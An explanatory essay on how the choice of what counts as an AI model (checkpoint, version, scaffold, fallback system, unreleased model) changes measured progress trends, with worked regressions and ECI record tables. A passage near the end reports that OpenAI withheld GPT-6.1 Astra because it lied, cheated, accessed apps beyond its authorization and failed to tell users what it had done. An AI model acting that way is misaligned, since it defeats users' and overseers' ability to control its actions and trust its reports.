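# What counts as a new AI model, and how the answer changes measured progress

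## What a "model" can mean, and how a progress trend is drawn

Researchers, companies and governments track progress in artificial intelligence largely by testing AI models and comparing their scores over time. They usually put the results in a chart, with each model plotted as a point by date and score. A line through the points shows the rate of progress, and forecasters can extend it.

In such charts, a "model" may be a neural network that a developer trained from scratch, the same network after a few more weeks of training, an experimental copy that no customer can use, or an old network inside new software. Whoever draws the chart has to decide which of these to count. That decision determines the number of points, their heights and their dates, and sometimes changes the rate of progress shown.

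What counts as a new model matters more than it did a few years ago. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and bigger initial training runs, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from training after the initial run and from extra computation when a model is used. These newer gains can arrive at any time between one initial run and the next.

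A dispute from November 2026 concerned whether to count unreleased models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to measure how much faster the company's models were improving than before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was 1.9, which it said was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR's 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are statistically hard to tell apart. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thinks the unreleased models matter anyway, because without them one can still argue that progress made a single jump and otherwise continued at the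 same rate. METR's capability update two weeks after its estimate, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), went back to public models.

### From a training run to a product

Suppose a developer builds a coding assistant on a language model named A. The work begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds a network huge amounts of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for general-purpose models. The network produced by one such run, before any further training to prepare it for use, is a *base model*.

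*Post-training* is all training after pre-training, including fine-tuning, in which the network learns from a smaller and more specific set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Throughout pre-training and post-training, the developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is a *checkpoint*. Training Model A produces hundreds of checkpoints, most of which nobody will use.

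A *version* is a checkpoint that a developer serves under a name or a dated identifier. If a developer sells a checkpoint built from a base model, then six months later trains the same base model further and sells the result as an update, there are two versions of one base model.

Developers differ in how strictly they tie a model name to one set of weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model identifier never change and that an updated version gets a new identifier. The software around the weights, such as the request router and the safety classifiers, can change, and Anthropic warns that this occasionally alters behaviour slightly. A name may also be only an alias for another name. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to "gpt-5.6-sol".

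Before anyone can test version A, someone has to choose its *configuration*, the settings it runs under. The two that matter most here are reasoning effort, which governs how much intermediate working the model writes before it answers, and the token budget, which caps the total text it may read and write (a token is a word or a piece of one). The same weights can score quite differently under a small budget and a large one.

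The coding assistant also needs to open files, run programs and react to errors, which a language model cannot do alone. A *scaffold* is the software that gives a model tools, manages its context (the text it has in view at each step) and runs it in a loop. Some people call this a "harness", and usage has not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "harness" for the loop that calls the model and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from, but acknowledges that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything that isn't the model. The broad sense is more useful for reading a chart, because the score depends on everything around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that a test of "an agent" tests the harness and the model working together.

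A *system* is one or more models together with their configuration and scaffold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

Most companies keep their training history private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own, so its Olmo 3 family provides a real count to compare with the invented one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two base models, with 7 and 32 billion weights. The team post-trained these into a "Think" variant that writes out its reasoning, an "Instruct" variant that answers directly, and an "RL-Zero" variant that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For the larger network, pre-training took about 47 days and post-training about 9. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published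 the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, which has a new version number but the same base model. The extension used about 12% as many chip-days as the main pre-training phase.

The number of models in this release depends on what counts as a model. The first page of the paper lists fourteen names, but these come from two base models, and the team also released every intermediate checkpoint.

### Four choices behind a chart

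The invented developer then trains two more base models, B and C. A tester measures the *time horizon* of each resulting system. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a fitted curve gives the system a stated chance of success, usually 50%. METR's best-known chart uses this measure. The numbers below are made up.

| Month | Result | Score (minutes) | Doublings above A | Beats all earlier results? |
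|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, standard scaffold | 10 | 0 | yes |
| 6 | Update of A, standard scaffold | 20 | 1 | yes |
| 12 | B, standard scaffold | 40 | 2 | yes |
| 15 | B, new scaffold | 80 | 3 | yes |
| 18 | Preview of C | 160 | 4 | yes |
| 21 | C as released, standard scaffold | 120 | 3.58 | no |

The preview scores higher than the product. Perhaps it ran with a token budget too expensive to offer to customers.

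Anyone drawing a trend from this table has to choose what to count. Counting base models gives three points, counting versions on sale gives four, and counting systems of any kind gives six. People who maintain a database of models have to make the same choice for every row. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of more than 3,700 models, gives each row a unique model name and records in a separate field which base model, if any, the entry came from.

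Whatever counts as the model, its score can also vary with its configuration. A tester can use the same settings and scaffold for every model, or look for the setup in which each one does best. Using the same setup can understate the ability of a model that works badly in the shared scaffold. If the setup is tailored, the score also depends on the tester's skill and effort, which may grow over the years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a tailored approach, in which staff pick a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks.

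A model's date can be ambiguous. C has a preview date and a release date three months apart. The 80 minutes at month 15 came from weights that had been on sale since month 12, so either month is defensible. Practice varies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the study that introduced time horizons, dates a model by its first public announcement, while Epoch AI's date field accepts a publication, announcement or release date.

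Finally, the size of a gain depends on which earlier result it is measured against. The released C is a threefold improvement in nine months over B in the standard scaffold, a 50% improvement in six months over B in the new scaffold, and 25% worse than its own preview. A news story about the launch could correctly report any of these comparisons.

### Fitting the line

The usual procedure has three steps.

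1. Keep the *record series*, the subset of results that beat every earlier result. People often call this the frontier. Some charts skip this step and use every result on a chosen list.
2. Take the logarithm of each score to base 2 and fit a straight line to it against the date by least squares, that is, choose the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance to the points. In base 2, one unit of height is one doubling.
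3. Read off the slope, in doublings per month, and divide 1 by it. This is the *doubling time*, the time in which the fitted exponential trend doubles.

In symbols, with t for the month, y for log2 of the score, and t̄ and ȳ for their averages:

y = a + b·t

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

doubling time = 1/b

Kwa and colleagues fitted the real time-horizon trend in the same way. They regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the release date and found a doubling time of 212 days for models from 2019 to early 2025.

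The strict list has one result per base model (A, B and the released C), taken at release in the standard scaffold. The months are 0, 12 and 21, with an average of 11, so the distances from the average are −11, 1 and 10. Their squares add up to 222. The heights, counted in doublings above A, are 0, 2 and 3.585. (Counting from A shifts the line down without changing its slope.) Because the distances add up to zero, ȳ drops out of the numerator, which leaves −11 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 10 × 3.585 = 37.85. The slope is 37.85/222 = 0.1705 doublings a month, so the doubling time is 5.9 months.

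The next trend uses every record set by any system. The released C is excluded because 120 does not beat 160, which leaves five points at months 0, 6, 12, 15 and 18. Their average is 10.2, their distances from it are −10.2, −4.2, 1.8, 4.8 and 7.8, and the squares of those distances add up to 208.8. With heights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the numerator is −4.2 + 3.6 + 14.4 + 31.2 = 45.0. The slope is 45.0 / 208.8 = 0.2155, so the doubling time is 4.6 months.

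The difference of a little over a month means that scores grow by a factor of 4.1 a year on the strict list and 6.0 on the record list, even though the developer and its models are the same in both cases. If both trends continued for two years, the factors would be 17 and 36.

Other lists are just as easy to defend:

| Which results count | Points | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| One per base model, at release, standard scaffold | 3 | 5.9 |
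| Every version on sale, standard scaffold | 4 | 5.9 |
| One per base model, with C dated by its preview | 3 | 5.1 |
| Every record by a system on sale | 5 | 5.6 |
| Every result, record or not | 6 | 5.2 |
| Every record by any system | 5 | 4.6 |

Adding the update of A to the strict list doesn't change the answer, because the update already lies almost on the trend line. Changing one model's date by three months, while keeping every score the same, lowers the answer by more than half a month. Including the preview changes the answer the most.

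The error bar of a fit describes the scatter of the results on the list, or the noise in each score, but it does not cover results that someone left off. The three points of the strict list all lie within 0.04 of a doubling of their line, so the fit is excellent by the usual statistical standards, even though the error bar does not account for the missing results.

Some trends are drawn without taking the logarithm of the score. For example, the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model estimated from results on many benchmarks, is measured in points per year. Two other terms are used when discussing the computation behind a model. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used, relative to a reference date. A *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same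 improvement as a given method.

### When a choice changes the rate

If a new scaffold doubles the score of every model, old and new, and the tester reruns them all with it, each point moves up by the same distance on the logarithmic scale. The trend line rises but keeps its slope, so the doubling time doesn't change. The higher level still matters to anyone who wants to know what systems can do today.

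Something similar happens in real data when the estimates of how long tasks take people change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's results with more realistic assumptions about those times. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa and colleagues had already explained why. Errors of this sort push all models the same way, so the slope deserves more trust than any single horizon. I would not extend that reassurance to the choice of models, since these variations all use the same list of models.

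The new scaffold changes the slope when later results use it more often than earlier ones. Suppose that it again doubles scores, and that the share of results using it rises evenly from none to all over two years. The average result then gains one extra doubling over those two years, or half a doubling a year. If the models themselves double their scores every 6 months, or twice a year, the chart shows two and a half doublings a year, and the doubling time appears as 12/2.5 = 4.8 months.

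Statisticians know this as omitted-variable bias. Let s be 1 for a result obtained with the new scaffold and 0 for any other, and let γ be the number of doublings the scaffold adds. The full relation is

y = α + β·t + γ·s + error

where β is the rate that would hold with the scaffold fixed. Someone who fits y on the date alone gets, on average,

b = β + γ·δ, with δ = Cov(s, t)/Var(t)

as long as the remaining error has no connection with the date. Here δ is the slope from a regression of s on t, or in plain words how fast the use of the scaffold spreads. In the two-year case β is 1/6 of a doubling a month, γ is 1 and δ is 1/24, so b is 5/24 and the doubling time is 24/5 = 4.8 months. With several omitted factors, each adds its own γ·δ.

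The product γ·δ is zero if the scaffold has no effect or if its use has no trend over time. A scaffold with a large effect therefore doesn't change the slope if it is equally common in early and late results, but even a modest effect can distort the slope if the scaffold spreads quickly. If every tester switches to the new scaffold at the midpoint of the two years, with results spread evenly over the window, δ rises to 1/16 and the apparent doubling time falls to 4.4 months. A chart of only the results after the switch shows the 6-month rate again. If early results came from generous token budgets and later ones from tight budgets, the chart instead understates the rate.

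The same reasoning applies if METR hired stronger people for its harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. The recorded human times for those tasks would then be too short. Harder tasks matter most for the scores of recent models, so the error would be larger for newer models and could change the doubling time.

Whether 4.8 months is a mistake depends on the question. If the question is how quickly training produces better networks, the scaffold's contribution should be excluded, and 6 months is the right answer. A company deciding when software will be able to take over a job cares about the whole system, so better scaffolds count as part of the progress.

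The formula also accounts for the gap in the invented example. A, its update and B lie exactly on a line with a doubling time of 6 months, or 2 doublings a year. That line reaches 2.5 doublings at month 15 and 3 at month 18. B with the new scaffold is half a doubling above the line, and the preview of C is a full doubling above it. The preview is also later, and a result's effect on the slope is proportional to its distance from the average date. The scaffold result adds 0.14 doublings a year to the slope and the preview adds 0.45, which brings the slope to 2.59 and the doubling time to 4.6 months. About three quarters of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from the preview, which no customer could use.

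## One name for several models, and several names for one model

Real product names identify models less clearly than the labels in the invented example did. A developer can change the weights behind a name, sell the same weights under two names, or use one name for several networks that each handle some of the requests. A chart that plots one point per product name can therefore count one model twice or show several models as a single point.

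### Updates under one name

The best-known case dates from 2023, when OpenAI offered a March and a June version of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the old and new versions the same questions. One task asked the models to think step by step and say whether a number was prime, using 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% in three months, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On a second arithmetic task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and 67.6% of its final answers changed. Answers can also change without an update, but much less often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two rates from the Chen, Zaharia and Zou study, 2.8% and 7.0%, at which a version disagreed with itself when asked again.

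Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the test showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The first version of the study asked whether numbers were prime but used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite.

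The balanced question set in the later edition allows a check. Always answering "composite" scores 50% on it, and the June version scored 51.1%. (It called 98.7% of the numbers composite. The paper gives 99.7%, but the two shares it adds up are 49.9% and 48.8%.) Chen and his co-authors also ran the questions without the request to think step by step:

| GPT-4 version | Plain question | Asked to think step by step |
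|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% |

The request added 24.4 points in March and almost nothing in June, because the June version did not follow it. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The June version scored 8.6 points lower than the March version on the plain question and 32.9 points lower with the request, so about three quarters of the drop comes from how the model responded to one instruction. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the main point. But the drop was more than a switch from one default answer to another, because the March version got most numbers of both kinds right when it wrote out its working.

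The distinction between changed behaviour and lost ability doesn't much help someone whose software depended on the old behaviour. But it matters a lot for a chart of what models can do, because the chart would show a loss of mathematical ability that a different prompt might have reversed.

Chen and his co-authors could choose which version to test, but people who use a chat product usually can't. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that OpenAI changes ChatGPT regularly, doesn't always give every user a change at the same time, and historically didn't always announce changes. Outsiders then have to infer updates from scores. Tu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatLog*, tested ChatGPT month after month and found that its scores changed in jumps rather than drifting steadily. Its score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension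 test, fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Results then held fairly steady until another jump between June and July. They suspected that new versions caused the jumps, but a score alone can't show whether the weights changed or another part of the system did.

The model can change without notice for developers too, if they use a name that the provider can redirect. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues queried ChatGPT-5 under one such name twice, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

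Some models keep the same name after a public update. Michaelov and colleagues list three versions of GPT-4o, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024, and warn that the default version can change with each release. Anthropic used the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both a model launched in June 2024 and its upgrade that October. Anthropic reported that the upgrade raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 33.4% to 49.0%. A leaderboard with a single row for Claude 3.5 Sonnet must omit one of these models or mix their results.

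### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

The same problem arises before a model has a final version. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. One checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10.

The success rate doubled, but ten attempts each is very little data. Fisher's exact test is the usual check for a table this small. Suppose that the two checkpoints are equally good, and that the 9 successes fell among the 20 attempts by chance. The probability that exactly k of them fall to the older checkpoint is

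P(k) = C(10, k) · C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up the cases from 0 to 3 gives 31,060/167,960, or 0.185. A gap at least as large in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37. Two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap this big more than a third of the time.

The result isn't evidence that the checkpoints are equal, either. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an experiment with ten attempts each would reach a p-value below 0.05 only about one time in eight. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes to reach that threshold against the older one's 3. AISI would need roughly fifty attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing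 the number of steps completed in each attempt would probably give more information from the same runs, because it distinguishes a failure at step 30 from a failure at step 3.

A chart with one point for "Claude Mythos Preview" could show 30%, 60% or the pooled 45%. Plotting 30% would make the next named model look like a bigger advance than plotting 60% would. A single point would also hide that two sets of weights were involved, so readers wouldn't know to ask whether the difference came from training or luck. METR at least labels the entry on its time-horizon chart as an early version of Mythos Preview.

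### Fable and Mythos

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two names for one model with different safeguards. This practice began in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and ranks them on a combined Intelligence Index, explains that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra guardrails for public use. The guardrails cover potentially harmful questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model by training on its answers.

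Fable and Mythos are two product names for one trained network. If both went into a trend fit with their own scores, the network would be counted twice. Leaving one out would also affect the result, because Fable is what the public can use, while Mythos is the better guide to what the network can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, points out that independent testers couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public.

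For part of June 2026, nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 because the company had withdrawn it. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis still ranked it first on its index with a score of 60, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, the best model then available. Either model could correctly be ranked first, depending on whether the ranking covered every model that had been built and tested or only those a customer could buy that day.

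### When several models answer under one name

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models. ChatGPT presented them as a single choice, and a program called a router picked one for each request. According to OpenAI's system card, easy questions went to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length, and smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit. Developers who paid for direct access chose the model themselves. A test score obtained through direct access therefore describes one of these models, while a ChatGPT user got a mixture that depended on the question and on how much they had already asked.

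Anthropic's fallback is a router for flagged prompts. Classifiers screen each prompt before it reaches Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers any prompt they flag. With direct access, flagged prompts are refused by default, but a tester can turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8. *The Batch* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, records the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so a tester who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with another model's work.

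Vals AI, another testing company, published scores for Fable 5 under two rules:

| Vals AI test | Opus 4.8's answers count | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

The rule hardly changes the overall index, but on the science questions it determines whether Fable 5 ranks near the top or far down the list. The 37.6-point gap between the two scores means that about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond came from the stand-in, Opus 4.8.

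A third rule is to leave out the tasks where another model stepped in. For Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Fable 5 a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks it completed itself, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. With the omitted tasks included, Fable 5's rate was 22.0%. The rule was still in use in November, when OpenAI advertised that its new GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on this test. OpenAI added that Fable's result excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). Leaving tasks out is fair to the network only if they are about as hard as the rest, and they may not be, because questions that trip a safety classifier are not a random sample.

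Artificial Analysis uses the first rule. It counted Opus 4.8's answers toward Fable 5's score, and it recorded a fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its index. Fable 5 scored 64.9 at launch, about 5 points ahead of the best model from any other developer. Without Opus 4.8's answers, the score would fall by an amount that depends on the weights of the affected tests, but the lead is small enough that the choice of rule could plausibly change which developer's model ranks first.

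Later labels are less consistent. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gives the entry "Claude Opus 5 (max)" a score of 61 and mentions only in a note among the model details that the company ran the index with the Opus 4.8 fallback enabled. The successor's entry, which led the index in late September 2026 with a score of 58, is labelled "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)". "Max" is the highest reasoning effort, and "with fallback" means that a second model may answer flagged questions. If the company scored this entry as it had scored Fable 5, the 58 belongs to a system of at least two models. The label omits the fallback model's name and the share of questions it answered.

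That share can't be carried over from Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, notes that biology and chemistry questions trigger the fallback in Fable 5 but not in Opus 5, so "with fallback" can describe quite different mixtures of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that blocked questions may lower a score but calls the effect immaterial. Given what happened to Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, that claim is easier to accept when a fallback is switched on.

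The same company also treats each effort setting as a separate model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* compares two releases but counts eleven models, five from the first and six from the second. Separate entries are sensible for a buyer, though they seem excessive for a database of training runs. On one test of office work, Opus 5's rating varied by 407 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, and the highest used about eight times as many output tokens. Its lead over Fable 5 on that test was 114 points. A chart that plots one result per model name usually shows the highest setting, which costs more per task than many customers would pay.

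The test behind a score can change even when the model's label stays the same. Opus 5 scored 61 on the index at launch in July. On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it 63 after upgrading the models that grade the answers and updating one of the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* later listed it at 44 on a revised index. Plotting these three scores by date would misleadingly suggest that Opus 5 had lost almost a third of its ability.

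### GPT-6.1 Astra, which nobody outside could test

A model can also have a name without being released. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In late September OpenAI held it back. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its scope and authorization, or at telling users what it had done.

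Public trackers that run their own tests couldn't count GPT-6.1 Astra because they had no access to it. They could have listed OpenAI's internal scores if the company had published them, but no outsider could have reproduced those scores. Fable 5, by contrast, stayed on the leaderboard after its withdrawal because Artificial Analysis had already tested it. The preview of OpenAI's o3 also had a public score, even before the released version existed.

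OpenAI did sell a smaller model called GPT-6.1 Sol, so a list of product names includes a GPT-6.1, though not the one that would have mattered for a record. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after it had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed once it had cut off the models' internet access. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports the company's claim that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than "its predecessor GPT-6 Astra" on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost.

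In the public record, the step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra took about eleven weeks, with no model in between. Inside the company there was a third model. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, asserted soon after the launch of GPT-6 Astra that GPT-6.1 already existed. If part of the gain was present in GPT-6.1, that part appears in the public record at least seven weeks late. A safety decision caused the delay, not the speed at which training was improving the models, and similar decisions could slow the public trend while the internal one continues.

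Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) notes that OpenAI can train the base of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra further, and that later models may come from it. Trackers could not list GPT-6.1 Astra, but its network might already be on their charts under another name. If GPT-6.2 Astra did come from that base, a list of base models should date the advance from the earlier training run, while a list of products should date it from November.

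### Dates, pinned versions and hashes

The oldest remedy is a dated identifier. It made Chen and his co-authors' comparison possible, and it separates the three versions of GPT-4o. Readers can tell from the dates that two results may come from different weights, but not what changed, whether the versions share a base model, or how large the difference is. Dates also help only if people report them, and many charts shorten the label to the product name.

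With pinning, the user requests one exact version of a model, and the provider agrees not to replace it. Anthropic's model identifiers work this way, but they don't pin the safety classifiers. *The Batch* observes that Anthropic can retune these classifiers at any time, so a score that includes their effects can become outdated. A looser or tighter classifier could change Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond by tens of points with no change to the model's weights.

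A pinned version can also disappear. Both versions of GPT-3.5 in the 2023 study have gone out of service, so nobody can repeat those tests. Michaelov and colleagues want providers to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give some assurance that users can rely on both. They know of no provider that does all of this. They recommend that researchers who have to use a closed model report the approximate version and the date of the test, which at least shows readers when they should not assume the same behaviour.

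Open weights allow a stronger check. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing even one number in the file gives a different string. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights, anyone who downloads them can confirm that they have the same network, even years later and without trusting the host. This doesn't work for a closed service. The company could publish a hash, but customers who see only the model's answers have no file to check against it.

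A matching hash shows only that two files contain the same weights. Two laboratories with identical files can still get different answers if they use different hardware or software, or if one stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Michaelov and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report these details, publish their code, and keep a copy of the model where they can, since a developer may update or remove even an open model. When two hashes differ, they don't show whether the files contain distantly related models or the same model before and after an hour of extra training.

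## From GPT-4 to GPT-5 to GPT-6: progress per generation and progress per year

People often judge how far apart two models are by the numbers in their names, comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 or GPT-6 with GPT-5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-5 scores about 24 points above GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points above GPT-5. The first gain took 29 months and the second took 13. Progress per generation therefore fell by about 30%, while progress per year rose by about 60%, from 10 points to 16.

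### How the ECI is built

No single benchmark can compare GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra well, because a test that suits one is far too easy or far too hard for the other. The ECI gets around this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

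C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model should get 50% when C equals D, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose ECI score rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

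On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI where GPT-4 scores 50%, the formula implies that GPT-5 would score 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 99.98%, a difference too small to measure. The evidence for the 17 points between them has to come from harder benchmarks. GPT-4 can still be compared with them because some of the models in between were tested on both the easier and the harder benchmarks.

Benchmark scores determine only relative positions, because adding 10 to every C and every D doesn't change any prediction. Epoch therefore fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. These two have no error bars, and every other model has a 90% interval for its position relative to them. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force later or larger models to score higher.

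Epoch AI merges results only for models with the same name and release day, according to its *Included benchmarks*, so each version of GPT-4o gets its own score. It takes each model's best result on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, so a score can combine a high-effort result on one benchmark with a medium-effort result on another. The score describes the upper end of what the model can do and may not match any single configuration. GPT-5's score of 150 is for the reasoning model that developers can call directly, not the mixture that ChatGPT's router served.

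Names still affect how many models are counted. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro came out on the same day. Epoch AI scores them separately in its ECI trend data, at 153.3 and 155.1, but lists GPT-5.2 Pro as a version of GPT-5.2 in its comparison of the United States and China.

When Epoch adds benchmarks or models, it re-estimates every score except the two fixed ones. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks, but the list of included benchmarks has grown to 59. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, and 126.2 in the September 2026 edition. Over the same period, the score of o3-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 148.8 to 147.5. These shifts are small compared with the gain from one generation to the next, but they are larger than the margins by which several models set records, so close scores should be compared within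 a single edition.

### Seventeen new records

The table lists every model that set an overall record in the edition of 1 September 2026. The gains come from unrounded scores.

| Released | Model | Developer | ECI | Gain on the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | – |
| Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 1.1 |
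| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 0.3 |
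| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 0.8 |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the leading model changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and that models stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for roughly a year, and the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

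In eight of the seventeen changes in the lead, OpenAI replaced its own model, so the count depends partly on how often OpenAI releases models and not only on competition between companies. It also depends on some very small margins. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and its 90% interval is almost 7 points wide. If a later edition reversed that order, GPT-4's lead would last until April 2024 and the count would fall to 16.

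### Leap or small step

The median gain in the table is 2.0 points. GPT-5 scored 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, which had come out two months earlier, so by this measure it was an ordinary release. The earlier edition puts the gain at 1.3. GPT-5's score falls within the 90% interval for o3-pro (146.0 to 151.3), so we can't tell from the index whether GPT-5 was the better model. For someone who had last used GPT-4, the improvement was 24 points, which would still be large after correcting for any plausible error in GPT-4's score.

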